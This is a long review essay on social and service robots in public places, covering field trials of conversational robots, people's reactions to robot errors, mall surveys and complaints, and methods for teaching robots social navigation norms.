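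A robot's remote operator can also respond too slowly. In *That Robot Stared Back at Me!*, Iwasaki, Zhou and colleagues (2019) controlled a Pepper robot remotely in a Kyoto spice shop for ten days. Of 164 groups of customers, 119 never gave it two replies in a row. One customer looked at Pepper for 3.6 seconds, got no greeting and turned back to the products. The researchers say that the time an operator needs to choose the next line is not a serious problem once people are talking with the robot, but this case suggests that it can be a problem before they start.

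*Nice surprise, more present than a machine* describes a two-day trial of a Pepper robot at a city service point in Finland. The researchers left out spoken input because Pepper heard and understood speech poorly in noisy places. Pepper talked and gestured, and people answered by pressing buttons on its tablet. The team recorded 44 sessions involving 89 people, some lasting nearly ten minutes. People used a quiz about the region in 86% of the sessions and a guide to the city's services in 20%.

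The buttons ruled out mishearing but limited what people could ask. Most of the experiences people reported were positive, though one visitor complained that the robot could only talk about things somebody had installed in it. A robot that talks but does not take spoken input is better suited to a quiz, where the possible answers are known in advance, than to a service desk, where people arrive with their own problems. About a quarter of the participants approached only after a researcher asked them to, so the trial overstates how readily people would use such a robot unprompted.

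The best-known Pepper failure took place in an Edinburgh supermarket run by the Margiotta family, who named the robot Fabio. Researchers at Heriot-Watt University had programmed it for a BBC series, *Six Robots & Us*. NZ Herald reported that the shop demoted the robot within days, after it gave customers unhelpful answers. According to Digital Trends, which described the broadcast, Fabio told a customer that milk was "in the fridge section" without saying where that was. It did not answer other customers, apparently because the shop was noisy.

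News reports said that the supermarket had fired the robot. Oliver Lemon, who led the research, told Axios in *What really happened to Fabio the robot* (2018) that "'Fired' is not what happened." He said the programme makers had thought it a humorous angle. Axios describes the trial as a week-long arrangement, and The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, also reported that the robot spent a week in the shop. The end of the trial is therefore weak evidence that the supermarket judged the robot a commercial failure. A television programme also has reason to pick the funniest moments.

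The answer about the milk was true, grammatical and on the right subject, but someone who asks where the milk is wants to be able to find it. A shop assistant who said only "in the fridge section" would seem lazy or sarcastic. People follow the norm of giving enough detail so automatically that a programmer could easily forget to write it down.

### Robots that run on language models

Language models have made that kind of answer much easier to avoid. For *Conversations with Andrea*, Heisler and Becker-Asano (2025) put an android running on ChatGPT 3.5 in the Mercedes-Benz Museum in Germany for six days in 2023. There was no prepared list of topics, and the 4,436 requests it received included small talk, personal questions and questions about the museum. Visitors held down a button while they spoke, so the robot did not have to detect when they had finished. It moved a hand to its ear while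 listening and struck a thinking pose while preparing an answer, so people could at least tell that its silence was not a refusal.

In interviews, 44 visitors most often asked for faster replies and more languages. The speech software could translate what visitors said into English, but the robot answered only in English, so someone could ask a question in German and get a reply they could not follow.

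Robots in malls have to judge when a visitor has finished speaking without the help of a button. Inoue and colleagues ran their guide robot for one day with the online speech recogniser alone and for another with voice activity projection added. *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation* (Okafuji, Inoue and Ohira, 2026) reports a test in a Japanese mall in January 2026. Every version of the robot used voice activity projection, and two also filled the wait before the reply. One used a fixed phrase, such as "I see". The other guessed where the visitor's sentence was going and prepared a few fitting words before it ended. If a visitor had got as far as "McDonald's", for example, the robot could begin its reply with "The burger shop" while a larger model worked out the directions.

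| Trial and version | Mean delay before the robot spoke | Mean further gap before the real answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inoue and colleagues: speech recogniser alone | 2.14 s | none |
| Inoue and colleagues: with voice activity projection | 1.15 s | none |
| Okafuji and colleagues: no filler | 2.45 s | none |
| Okafuji and colleagues: fixed filler | 0.94 s | 0.74 s |
| Okafuji and colleagues: fitted opening | 1.15 s | 0.43 s |

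The two trials used different language models and measured delay differently, so comparisons are valid only within each trial. Neither measurement included the time the speech recogniser took to produce its text, so visitors may have waited longer than the table shows.

In the 2026 trial, the silences totalled 2.45 seconds without a filler, 1.68 with a fixed filler and 1.58 with one fitted to the visitor's question. A fixed filler therefore shortened the silence considerably, but tailoring it saved only another tenth of a second. Tailoring also introduced new errors, and the researchers judged 20 of the 251 fitted fillers to be breakdowns. When a visitor asked where the clothes shop UNIQLO was, for example, the robot began with "Are you looking for something?", which was more irritating than a meaningless "I see" would have been.

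It is less clear how much visitors benefit from faster replies. In the 2025 trial, they rated the faster robot's conversation as smoother (6.13 against 4.67 on a seven-point scale) and also rated the robot better for ease of use and meeting expectations. The other twelve ratings, including frustration with the response speed, did not differ significantly. Only 15 people rated each version, and at least one of the fifteen comparisons could easily have reached significance by chance.

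Behaviour changed even less. Visitors answered the faster robot slightly sooner, but they rephrased themselves and talked over it about as often as they did with the slower one. Of those who used the slower robot, 11% left mid-conversation, compared with 14% for the faster one. Okafuji and colleagues found no significant differences in any of their four ratings, with 30 questionnaires per version. Samples of this size could miss a moderate effect, but the results don't support the idea that a one-second delay is the main reason people leave. People may be more patient with a slow robot than with a slow clerk, at least the first time they talk to a robot.

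What the robot says after a pause may also affect how people interpret the pause. In *More than Chit-Chat* (2024), 25 volunteers made small talk with two versions of a robot. All five people who commented on the basic version's delay described it negatively, for example as "awkward", while all six who commented on the improved version's delay described it positively, for example as "thoughtful". Very few people commented, and the volunteers were not in a public place. But people also judge one another's pauses by what follows, taking a pause as thought if the answer is good and as confusion if it is poor.

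None of these trials compared a language model with a keyword system in the same place, so the improvement in language has to be inferred. In the 2025 mall trial, visitors rated even the slower robot 5.80 out of seven for the content of its speech but only 4.67 for the smoothness of the conversation, which suggests that its replies were better than their timing.

A language model would probably have handled several of the exchanges at the library, such as a "how are you" and a "yes" in one turn, or a greeting that was also a goodbye. It would not by itself have stopped Pepper from cutting in after an "uh", because Pepper makes that decision before the model receives any text. Tisserand and colleagues warn that a language model might also create new problems, such as offering to walk a visitor to the right shelf when the robot cannot leave its spot.

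Newer systems process speech without first turning it into text, and some can listen while they talk. They could shorten the delay and let people interrupt. Okafuji and colleagues note that many working robots still use the older chain of programs because it gives operators clearer control over safety and what the robot says. A mall that is legally responsible for its robot's statements might reasonably accept slower replies to keep that control.

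Trials in which staff are on hand to help volunteers may also make these conversations look easier than they are. *Guide robots' acceptance in organizations* (Marmor, Leoste and Heidmets, 2026) found that users in Estonia were less confident with a guide robot in everyday settings than in guided demonstrations. The researchers did not assign people to the two settings at random, so the groups may already have differed. Still, someone alone with a robot in a busy lobby has nobody to suggest wording it will understand, and strangers can watch them fail.

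Conversations with groups remain the hardest for robots to handle. Lala and colleagues report that the robots at the Osaka Expo, which used GPT-4.1, gave coherent and relevant replies, though privacy rules prevented a formal evaluation. The android ERICA held 513 conversations there, many with pairs of visitors. It asked each person in a pair to take a turn as the main speaker for about a minute. This kept the conversation orderly, but it also meant the robot didn't have to work out who was talking to whom.

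In the other Expo demonstration, a visitor talked with two small robots. A remote operator spoke through one, and the other was autonomous but spoke only when the operator pressed a button. Only the operator's robot had its microphone switched on. Some visitors turned and talked to the autonomous robot, as people do with someone who has just spoken to them. The microphone on the operator's robot could not pick up their words properly, the robot they were facing stayed silent, and the conversation stalled.

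## What people's reactions reveal and what they hide

A robot that has talked over a visitor or parked outside a toilet usually gets no warning from its own software, because every part is working as intended. The people around it know that something is wrong, and they often show it through social signals such as looks, smiles, gestures, movements and remarks. A robot with cameras and a microphone could in principle use these signals to notice its own violations. Robots have already detected errors this way in laboratories, where people stay in view and have little else to react to.

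### A coffee robot in a hallway

In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people also react reliably outside the laboratory. They put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks, six hours a day, with no experimenter standing by. Customers stepped into a taped area where cameras recorded them, ordered on a touch screen and paid on the honor system. They then watched the arm load a capsule, place a cup, press the button and deliver the drink. The robot spoke only to warn people who reached into its workspace.

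The team programmed four mistakes, which occurred at random and at most once per coffee. The robot could leave out the capsule or the cup, fail to press the button, or fail to pick up the finished drink. It then corrected the mistake so that customers got what they had paid for. It also made unplanned mistakes, such as dropping a capsule on the floor, which it did not correct.

Forty-nine people took part in 39 interactions, 13 of which involved groups of two to seven. They experienced 43 errors and reacted to 42 of them. Most often they smiled, talked, leaned in for a better view or tried to help the robot.

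People on their own rarely explained what they had seen. Stiber and colleagues counted the errors for which someone did more than say that an error had happened, for instance by describing the result or guessing at the cause. Groups did this for 96% of their errors (22 of 23) and people on their own for 15% (3 of 20). When the robot dropped a capsule, one customer's "Oh no" was soon followed by an explanation of why no coffee would come out.

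People in groups talk because they have each other to talk to, and the microphone picks up everything they say. Groups produced 2.81 informative sentences a minute, compared with 0.20 for people on their own, but also 4.18 irrelevant ones, compared with 0.10. A robot listening to a group therefore has to work out which remarks are about the coffee.

In the Amsterdam study of robots on pavements, people walking alone gave way earlier than pairs or larger groups. If lone pedestrians are as quiet as the lone coffee drinkers, a robot that relied on spoken comments would get the least feedback from the people who gave way earliest.

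### How much a smile tells the robot

A reaction helps a robot detect an error only if people react differently when nothing is wrong. Stiber and colleagues recorded the same signals during errors and during the rest of each interaction.

| Signal | Share of the 43 errors | Share of the 39 interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
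| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Recording the robot | 7% | 44% |

Suppose that a robot checks a customer's face at 1,000 moments and that 100 of them, a number invented for this example, come just after an error. Based on the percentages in the table, the customer would smile at 60 of those 100 moments and at 558 of the other 900. About 10% of the 618 smiles would therefore follow an error. Because 10% of all the moments follow an error, detecting a smile would barely help the robot identify its errors.

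Customers look shocked at 23 of the 100 moments when the robot makes an error and at 27 of the other 900. The chance that the robot has made an error is therefore 46% when a customer looks shocked (23 of 50), compared with 10% overall. If the robot apologised whenever a customer looked shocked, 27 of its 50 apologies would be unnecessary, and it would miss the 77 errors at which nobody looked shocked.

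This calculation compares two columns with different denominators. The first gives a share of errors, and people's initial reaction to an error lasted about nine seconds on average. The second gives a share of whole interactions, which averaged more than five minutes. People have far more time to smile in five minutes than in nine seconds, so smiling may well become more frequent around errors even though the two percentages are nearly equal. The same mismatch probably makes the shocked expression look less informative than it is.

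The numbers are also small, with shocked expressions occurring at about ten errors and in one interaction outside the errors. The coders analysed errors and ordinary moments separately, so they knew which they were watching. Someone who knows that a robot has just dropped a cup may be quicker to call a face shocked.

Even a clear reaction can mean that the robot has done something right. Some customers who had seen the robot fail to pick up a capsule leaned in, smiled or gave a thumbs up when it succeeded the next time. Interpreting those reactions would require knowing what the person remembered from the previous visit.

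Stiber and colleagues suggest using gaze and the surrounding scene to work out what people are reacting to, and giving more weight to signals that several members of a group share. This would help a robot discount one person laughing at a text message. But members of a group also react to one another, so when four people laugh together, one may be reacting to the robot and the others to that person's laughter.

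### Would norm violations draw the same reactions?

The coffee robot's planned errors were technical failures, and customers had good reason to watch for them because they wanted a drink and could see whether there was a cup under the spout. A bystander cut off by a delivery robot only wants to get past it, and the robot may be doing its task without any technical failure that the bystander could point to.

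Reactions can also come too late. In the coffee study, customers took 19 seconds on average to show a first reaction after they could have noticed the error. The delays varied greatly, so a few very slow reactions probably raised the average. But most encounters on a pavement end within a few seconds, and a person who shakes their head after that is behind the robot. The study also left passers-by out of its analysis, and they are most of the people a cleaning or delivery robot meets.

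One finding suggests that the signals could extend to norm violations. The robot intentionally gripped cups tightly, took two cups at a time to protect people from the heat, and pulled hard on the capsule dispenser, but some customers considered these actions mistakes. Their judgement depended on what they expected, as it does with a norm violation. Stiber and colleagues do not report how people reacted to these three actions separately, so it's hard to know how much weight to give this finding.

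Giuliani and colleagues directly compared norm violations with technical failures, using videos of a bartender robot and three other robots. The videos contained 427 violations and 151 failures. The table gives the average number of times each signal occurred per situation, not percentages.

| Signal | Per norm violation | Per technical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Laughing aloud | 0.10 | 0.33 |
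| Looking at the experimenter | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Commenting to others in the group | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Looking at the robot's head | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Saying something to move the task along | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Repeating such a sentence | 0.36 | 0.26 |

People kept interacting with the robot after a norm violation, but after a technical failure they turned to the other humans, laughing with them or looking to the experimenter for help. Giuliani and colleagues think people can tell when a problem is purely technical and then stop addressing the robot. If so, the lively reactions to the coffee robot would lead us to expect too strong a reaction to norm violations, which drew fewer smiles, less laughter and fewer comments to companions.

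Repetition may be a more useful sign for a robot that talks. Someone who repeats a sentence probably thinks the robot hasn't dealt with it properly, and software can detect repetition more easily than it can interpret a smile. But part of this result arises because robots that failed to understand people often asked them to repeat themselves, and they did. Repetition also doesn't help robots that people rarely talk to, such as floor cleaners.

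A robot could not use these averages to classify a single event. For laughter during technical failures, the standard deviation was three times the mean, which suggests that most failures drew no laughter and a few drew a lot. The researchers also selected videos that contained at least one error and compared kinds of error, so their table could help a robot guess what kind of problem it has caused but not detect whether it has caused one.

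### Laughing at a rude robot

People may react differently to two violations that would both be rude coming from a person. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020) had 80 people at Yale each play thirty rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a small humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. In the middle ten rounds, the robot did something unusual the first two times it lost.

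The robot behaved differently with each group of twenty people. With one group it cheated, changing its hand to the winning gesture and announcing that it had won. With another it swore. With a third it conceded the round but added, "you still suck at this game." With the control group it said that it needed to stretch its hand, and did so.

All three violations produced much more visible emotion than the stretching. Swearing and insults amused people significantly more often than cheating did, while cheating drew more anger, confusion and surprise. Cheating also made people talk more. On average, players in the cheating group spoke 35% of all their words during the two rounds in which the robot cheated. The figure was 15% for insults, 10% for swearing and 7% for stretching, and 7% is also the share expected for two of the thirty rounds if people talked equally in each. The difference in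 speech between cheating and insults fell just short of statistical significance.

The most likely explanation for the amusement seems to be that players lost nothing when a toy-sized robot insulted them, whereas cheating changed the result of the round. The experiment did not test this explanation. If it is right, a robot that blocks a wheelchair user is more like the robot that cheats than the one that swears, because the person loses something.

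From this experiment, a robot that counted smiles as approval would wrongly conclude that people like being sworn at. Participants may have enjoyed it once, in a laboratory, from a machine they would not meet again, but that would not justify having a hospital's reception robot insult patients.

Smiles can also hide irritation. Giuliani and colleagues cite an experiment in which 90% of participants smiled while filling in a web form designed to frustrate them. They suspect that their own participants were frustrated too, but had not asked them how they felt. In their videos, people in groups laughed aloud more often than people on their own, an average of 0.30 times per error situation compared with 0.05. Some of that laughter was probably meant to show friends that the person did not mind looking silly in front of a robot.

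### What people keep to themselves

When people step aside early enough, the robot's sensors detect only clear floor and record no problem. Other people freeze. Giuliani and colleagues noticed that people often stood still at the start of an error, and Stiber and colleagues saw the same response to 14% of the errors in their study. Freezing can mislead a robot on a pavement because someone who has stopped in alarm looks much like someone who has politely stopped to let it go first, and the robot should drive on only in the second case.

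Some people hide their reactions from one another. Tigerstetd, Eriksson and Kuvaja-Adolfsson (2025), in *Customer Experience and Social Robots*, spent about twenty hours watching customers meet two humanoid robots in a Helsinki supermarket. Most customers smiled, and many thanked the robots or took photos. Others looked slightly scared when a robot began to move and pretended they had not set it off. Some watched secretly from a distance or left as soon as the robot responded. People grew braver when they saw somebody else try a robot. The researchers took notes by hand and give no counts, so the paper doesn't show how common the secrecy was.

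These customers were managing how they looked to other shoppers, as people ordinarily do among strangers, so a robot could easily mistake their embarrassment for lack of interest. It could also respond badly by turning towards someone who was hoping that nobody had noticed.

Filming is harder still to interpret. In the hallway study, people recorded the coffee robot in 44% of interactions. On Fifth Avenue in December 2026, dozens of people gathered round a walking humanoid called Futurist, and many filmed it in silence, according to Japan Today's *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers*. One passer-by showed a companion a photo of the robot, said "It was staring me down," and called it "Freaky." Anyone counting raised phones would have mistaken taking that photo for admiration. A raised phone can also hide a person's facial expression from the robot.

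The remark about staring could be a complaint about the robot's conduct or its looks. The robot broke the rule against staring if it turned its head to follow the passer-by, but if its eyes only seemed to point that way, the person was objecting to its design. The robot's record of its head movements might show which happened.

People react less to a robot as its novelty wears off. In the hallway study, seven of the 49 people came back to the coffee robot. Five of the seven stopped filming it, and three lost interest, walking away while it worked or looking at their phones. The robot would have had fewer reactions to learn from, even though its mistakes mattered just as much to somebody waiting for coffee. People who never returned left no later reactions. At least eight other visits ended before anyone ordered, and the study's analysis excludes them. Some of those visitors may not have wanted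 coffee.

### Why mall surveys are so favourable

People in shopping malls often respond warmly when researchers ask them about robots. *Monitoring the Acceptance of a Social Service Robot in a Shopping Mall* reports the first two surveys of a planned three-year project. One asked about the idea of a robot in the mall, and the other about the robot itself. Acceptance was high, particularly in the second survey. The researchers warn that people tend to respond positively in field trials, and that much less is known about their attitudes once a robot is familiar.

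Another problem is that only some people respond to a robot. Fraune, Šabanović and Kanda (2019), in *Human Group Presence, Group Characteristics, and Group Norms Affect Human-Robot Interaction*, placed a humanoid guide robot in an Osaka mall on 21 days and analysed about twelve hours of video of 2,714 visitors. About 15% came close enough for the robot to start talking to them, and half of those left within about 37 seconds.

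The team offered its questionnaire only to people who had stayed to hear at least three sentences from the robot. Over the 21 days, 375 people filled it in. Twelve of them said they were alone, although more than half of the visitors on film were. People on their own approached the robot 4% of the time, compared with 38% for people in groups of mixed ages. The answers therefore provide a good deal of information about families on an outing but very little about lone shoppers who walked past.

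Those who did approach may have been following their companions. Visitors were much more likely to interact with the robot if someone from their own group had just done so. Fraune and colleagues describe this as following a group norm, but caution that groups of family and friends were also more likely to be in the mall for fun. Either way, most of the people in a group around a robot may just be waiting for one companion who is interested in it.

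The favourable surveys and the reports of trouble at airports and on pavements can both be accurate, because they concern different people and different robot behaviour. The Osaka robot stood still and waited for visitors, so it could not drive into a queue. A researcher typed in the destinations people asked for, so the robot did not mishear them. Its visitors had chosen to approach it, whereas the mother who had to pull her child out of a cleaning robot's way had not chosen the encounter and was not surveyed.

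A fairer survey would run for months and stop people at random as they leave the building, including those who do not remember seeing a robot. Until someone does this, high acceptance in a mall is good evidence only of how people who like to try robots respond to them.

### Children who block the way

Children often react to robots more openly than adults, but their reactions are not necessarily easier to use as feedback. When researchers took a Pepper robot to a mall for a day, children quickly surrounded it once other people, especially adults, were interacting with it. A robot surrounded this way cannot go anywhere, yet everyone around it reacts cheerfully.

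Some children obstruct robots on purpose. Fraune and colleagues cite a study by Brščić and colleagues, which found that groups of unaccompanied children were more aggressive towards a robot than children who were alone. But Fraune and colleagues also cite research in a learning setting, where groups of children were no more negative towards robots than individuals. So being in a group does not by itself make children hostile. The absence of adults, the lack of anything else to do with the robot, or both may matter more, but two studies in different settings are not enough to tell which.

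Many field studies judge an interaction by whether people smile, come close, stay for a long time and return. A child who keeps jumping in front of a robot does all of these, so the interaction scores well. A robot trained to increase that score would learn to be easy to block. Pleading or beeping each time might only encourage the child. The child may also be learning how the robot behaves, which is reasonable because they share the pavement with it.

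People block robots for different reasons. The Star's *A woman was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (2026) reports on a woman in Pennsylvania who blocked a pavement robot in protest. An obstacle sensor would not distinguish her from a child playing, a commuter reading a message, or somebody who cannot get down the kerb, but the right response depends on why the person is there. Waiting quietly would suit the commuter and the person at the kerb, but it wouldn't address the protester's objection to the robot being there.

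### Complaints and removals

Complaints reach the operator long after the encounter, and only from people who know where to send them and think it is worth the trouble. But a complaint includes a reason, unlike a startled look, and it can come from people the robot's cameras never saw.

At the end of August 2026, a woman out running in Chicago filmed a cluster of delivery robots filling the pavement and posted the video with the caption "Run route was crowded this morning." ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that the company, Coco, apologised and said a deployment error had made several robots change route at once as they left their station. The runner was complaining about the robots' conduct, since they would have been in people's way whatever they looked like. Because she phrased her complaint as a joke, software could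 easily score it as positive.

Other objections do not depend on anything a particular robot has done. *My pavements are not for sale*, a campaign page from the British walking charity Living Streets, invites people to write to their council leader. According to the page, half of Britons think delivery robots should not be allowed on pavements, and four in five think they could cause problems for blind and disabled pedestrians. These figures come from a campaigner, and the page does not explain how they were collected. Still, a question put to the general public reaches people who would never stop to fill in a form beside a robot, which may partly explain why the answers are so much less favourable than in the malls.

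Better-behaved robots would satisfy some of these critics, such as those who worry about collisions, but not someone who thinks a company should not use the pavement for deliveries at all. The Star's *Sally the robot was coming to a New York school* (2026) reports that a school cancelled a robot called Sally before it arrived. Students had helped to design it as a young woman with dark hair and an upbeat personality, and outrage followed. Since Sally never arrived, people cannot have been objecting to how it behaved at the school.

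A hospital in Nanjing removed a robot because of how it looked. On 25 November 2026, a visitor to Jiangsu Province Hospital posted that a lifelike humanoid there had frightened him. The robot, meant to answer patients' questions, had a woman's face, long dark hair and a white medical coat, and it stood with its head hanging down, facing the top of an escalator. Staff took it away the next day after a complaint that it was scary, according to *医院机器人吓人 恐怖谷效应 仿真机器人的惊吓风波* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal China.com (中华网). By that afternoon, the post had 15,000 likes. The likes measure how widely the picture appealed online, and it is unclear how many visitors had complained.

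The robot was switched off, so its head drooped. Staff said that it blinked, talked and looked all right when it was running. By the rough test, the complaint was about its looks, since it caused unease without doing anything. Even if the robot had monitored faces perfectly while running, it would have missed the fright that led to its removal, because it was off at the time.

Commenters blamed the uncanny valley, the idea that people feel uneasy about figures that look almost human. In the China Youth Daily commentary *“把人吓飞”的仿真机器人进医院，合适吗*, 席 (2026) adds that people came up the escalator and met the figure without warning, in a place where they were already tense. 席 also asks why a robot that answers questions needs to look human when simpler machines can already do the job.

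Those three problems have different remedies. Staff could have moved the robot away from the escalator, covered it when it was off, or replaced it with a plainer one. They removed it instead, which was quick and considerate to patients, but it meant that nobody found out whether moving it a few metres or covering it would have been enough.

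## Teaching robots norms that nobody states

A frown or complaint comes only after the robot has bothered somebody, so designers also try to build norms into the software that plans its movements. This software usually gives each possible path a penalty and chooses the path with the lowest. A norm can influence the robot only if breaking it raises a path's penalty. Since nobody has written most of these norms down, the hard part is working out what the penalties should be.

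### Costs that engineers write by hand

A simple approach is to surround each person with a zone and penalize paths that enter it. The software uses people's positions and a few numbers chosen by an engineer, such as the width of the zone, to plan a path that keeps clear of people unless the detour is too long. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation* (Karwowski, Szynkiewicz and Niewiadomska-Szynkiewicz, 2024) divides what people need from a robot moving among them into physical safety, perceived safety, natural motion and compliance with social norms. Zones mostly help with safety. Complying with norms requires much more information about the situation.

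Suppose a cleaning robot has to get to the other side of a queue like the one at the airport café, and it takes the path with the lowest total penalty. The path through the queue has a penalty of 6 for its length and 2 for passing close to people, a total of 8. The way round is longer and has a penalty of 9, so the robot drives through. If an engineer adds a penalty of 5 for splitting a group, the total for the path through the queue rises to 13 and the robot goes round.

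The new penalty works only if the robot can recognise a queue. The engineer also has to anticipate queues, suitcases and toilet doors, and decide how long a detour the robot should make for each.

Even the distance a robot should keep from people is hard to set by hand. Shiomi, Zanlungo and colleagues point out in *Towards a socially acceptable collision avoidance for a mobile robot* that ideas about social distance usually come from situations with two people, who are often standing still. To apply these distances in a moving crowd, an engineer has to calibrate them against the paths of real pedestrians, and may have to adjust them again when a corridor fills up.

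### Treating people as forces

Shiomi's team used the social force model instead, which comes from research on crowds. In this model, a goal pulls each pedestrian forward and other people push them away, as if by physical forces:

dv/dt = (v₀ − v) / τ + the sum of the pushes from other people

Here v is the pedestrian's velocity, v₀ is their preferred velocity, and τ is roughly how long they take to return to it. In the simplest version, a person at distance d pushes with strength A × exp(−d / B), where A is the maximum strength and B sets how far the push reaches.

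Pedestrians also react to where others are heading. The version that steered the robot therefore replaces d with d′, the distance between the two at their closest point if both keep their present course:

push = A × (v / t) × exp(−d′ / B)

The new factor is the pedestrian's speed divided by the time left until that closest point, so the push grows as the meeting approaches.

To find A and B, the team told 14 people that the robot would not change course, then had each of them walk towards it nine times in a mall corridor. A search program then looked for the values that best reproduced their paths. A was lower for the robot than for another person (0.62 against 1.13) and B was higher (1.07 against 0.71), so people's reaction to the robot was weaker at close range but extended further. Because the robot accelerated slowly and could not step sideways, the researchers raised both values by half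 before using them to steer it.

They compared the pedestrian model with an older planner, which assumes that pedestrians will keep the same velocity and finds an efficient path. In the first test, 25 people walked towards the robot under each planner. With the pedestrian model, the robot began to turn aside about eight metres away. With the older planner, it turned much later, and the person did most of the avoiding. People rated the pedestrian model better overall and for letting them walk unobstructed at their own speed. The average closest distance differed by only 11 cm (87 cm with the pedestrian model and 76 cm with the older planner), so the earlier turn probably mattered more than the extra room.

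The team then ran the robot in the mall for two hours with each planner and filmed everyone who came within five metres. Two coders marked an encounter as unsafe if the person seemed to fear a collision and abruptly changed speed or direction, for example by jumping aside. They found six unsafe encounters out of 168 (3.6%) with the older planner and none out of 160 with the pedestrian model.

If the planners were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. That is reasonable evidence, although it rests on six people being startled. Eight laser scanners in the surroundings also tracked the pedestrians for the robot, which is more support than it would have on a street.

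The model can steer a robot around some groups without recognising them as groups. When the robot headed for several people at once, the pushes the model assigned to each person added up and turned it aside. With the older planner, the robot drove at a group, and its members had to move apart to let it through.

The same arithmetic could fail at a queue, because a robot heading for the middle of a gap gets equal pushes from the left and right, which cancel out. Shiomi and colleagues acknowledge that their model also leaves out which side people pass on, who has priority and how to behave around groups. Because the model treats every encounter as symmetrical, it cannot represent a rule that the person with the buggy goes first.

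### Inferring costs from what people do

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the costs of paths from observed behaviour. The software takes recordings of people walking, or of somebody driving the robot, and a list of features that might matter, such as a path's length, how close it passes to other people and whether it splits a group. It then calculates a weight for each feature. A path's cost is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.

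Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a formula that later work on pedestrians adopted:

P(path) = exp(−cost) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Each extra unit of cost divides a path's probability by about 2.7, so people usually take low-cost paths but sometimes take higher-cost ones. At the café, where the two paths cost 8 and 9, the formula predicts that 73% of people will cut through the queue. Adding the cost of 5 for splitting a group lowers this to less than 2%.

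To learn that cost, the software repeatedly compares the paths its formula predicts with the recorded ones:

new weight = old weight + step size × (predicted average of the feature − recorded average)

Suppose 2 in 100 walkers in the recordings cut through the queue. If the weight for splitting a group starts at zero, the formula predicts that 73 in 100 will. The predicted rate is too high, so the weight goes up until the two rates match, at about 4.9.

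Many sets of weights can explain the same behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues note that even setting them all to zero would work, since every path would then be equally good. Their method chooses the probabilities that match the recorded averages without adding further preferences. They tested it on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The route it predicted as most likely shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The drivers evidently had preferences beyond speed, and the method recovered some of these without anyone stating them.

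Pedestrians are harder to model than taxis because each one reacts to the others. In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues therefore calculated the joint probability of everyone's paths, including the robot's. Their features included travel time, acceleration, closeness to others, the side on which people pass and whether somebody walks through a group. One of their two datasets came from an hour of four people walking between numbered stations. They had the participants memorise newspaper articles at each station to distract them from walking.

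Ten people then watched animations of real and computed paths and tried to tell them apart. They judged 68% of the paths from this method to be human, compared with 35% of those from a social force model and 79% of the real human paths. Gao and Huang report that the method also let a robotic wheelchair pass two people walking together in a hallway without going between them.

The method fails when a situation is missing from the data. Suppose all the recordings come from a corridor where nobody queues. Neither the recorded paths nor the predicted ones split a queue, because there is none to split. The difference in how often they do so is therefore zero, and the weight stays at its starting value. If that value is zero, the robot will drive through a queue when it meets one.

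A recording of people who walk past hundreds of queues and always go round would also contain no split queues. But the formula would wrongly predict that many people would cut through, so the weight would rise. The recordings therefore need to include chances to break the norm, even if nobody takes them.

The list of features can cause trouble too. *Learning Early Social Maneuvers for Enhanced Social Navigation* (2024) points out that choosing features in advance moves the designer's assumptions from the costs to the features. If the list has no feature for splitting groups, the software has to account for the detours round queues in some other way. It might double the weight on closeness, which would raise the cost of the path through the queue from 8 to 10 and send the robot round. But the robot would then also avoid gaps between strangers that people would walk through.

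### Learning from corrections

Recordings of pedestrians show how people walk, which may differ from how they want a robot to drive. In *Learning Human-Aware Robot Navigation from Physical Interaction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kollmitz, Koller and colleagues, 2020), participants instead pushed on the robot's force-sensitive shell to show how it should pass them, and the software learned from these demonstrations.

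A push is easier to learn from than a frown because it has a direction and happens at a definite point on the path. Volunteers in an experiment also know what the push is for, but on a street the robot would have to distinguish corrections from other pushes. The window cleaner who kicked a delivery robot in England wanted it to hurry up, and a child who shoves one may want to see what happens. People who step aside would not correct the robot, so it would learn only from people bold enough to push it.

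The robot would get looks and remarks from more people, but these are too ambiguous to use for adjusting its costs automatically. Staff takeovers are probably a better source of feedback. When the airport supervisor drove a robot out of the crowd at a gate, the time and place showed where the software had failed, and the supervisor knew the job. But the takeover did not show whether the robot should have left earlier or never gone there, so somebody would have to record the reason.

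### Asking a general model about the scene

A vision-language model takes images and a written question and produces a written answer. It learns from huge amounts of text and pictures, some of which describe or show people queuing, waiting for friends and guarding their luggage, so it might recognise a queue even if the robot's own recordings contain none, and supply the missing penalty of 5.

*Social-LLaVA* (2025) describes an early test in which a real robot avoided interrupting people's conversation. The model's descriptions controlled the robot only through a fixed table of three actions: go straight, turn left and turn right. The paper also warns that vision models of the time had trouble distinguishing left from right and near from far.

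Newer systems leave the steering to conventional software. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), a planner finds several paths that avoid collisions, and the model picks the one that best fits social conventions. In tests on a real robot, this approach followed social conventions better and reached goals more efficiently than the methods it was compared with.

*G2-Nav* (Liao, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses the model to score nearby people and objects for a path planner. Other software first lists them, with their estimated distance and movement. The model receives this list and three camera images taken a second apart. It gives each person or object a score from 1 to 5 for how important it is to avoid, 0 if it is irrelevant, or −1 if it is somebody worth following. The scores determine how strongly each area of a map repels or attracts the robot, and an ordinary planner finds a path across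 the map. Engineers can inspect the map to see why the robot turned.

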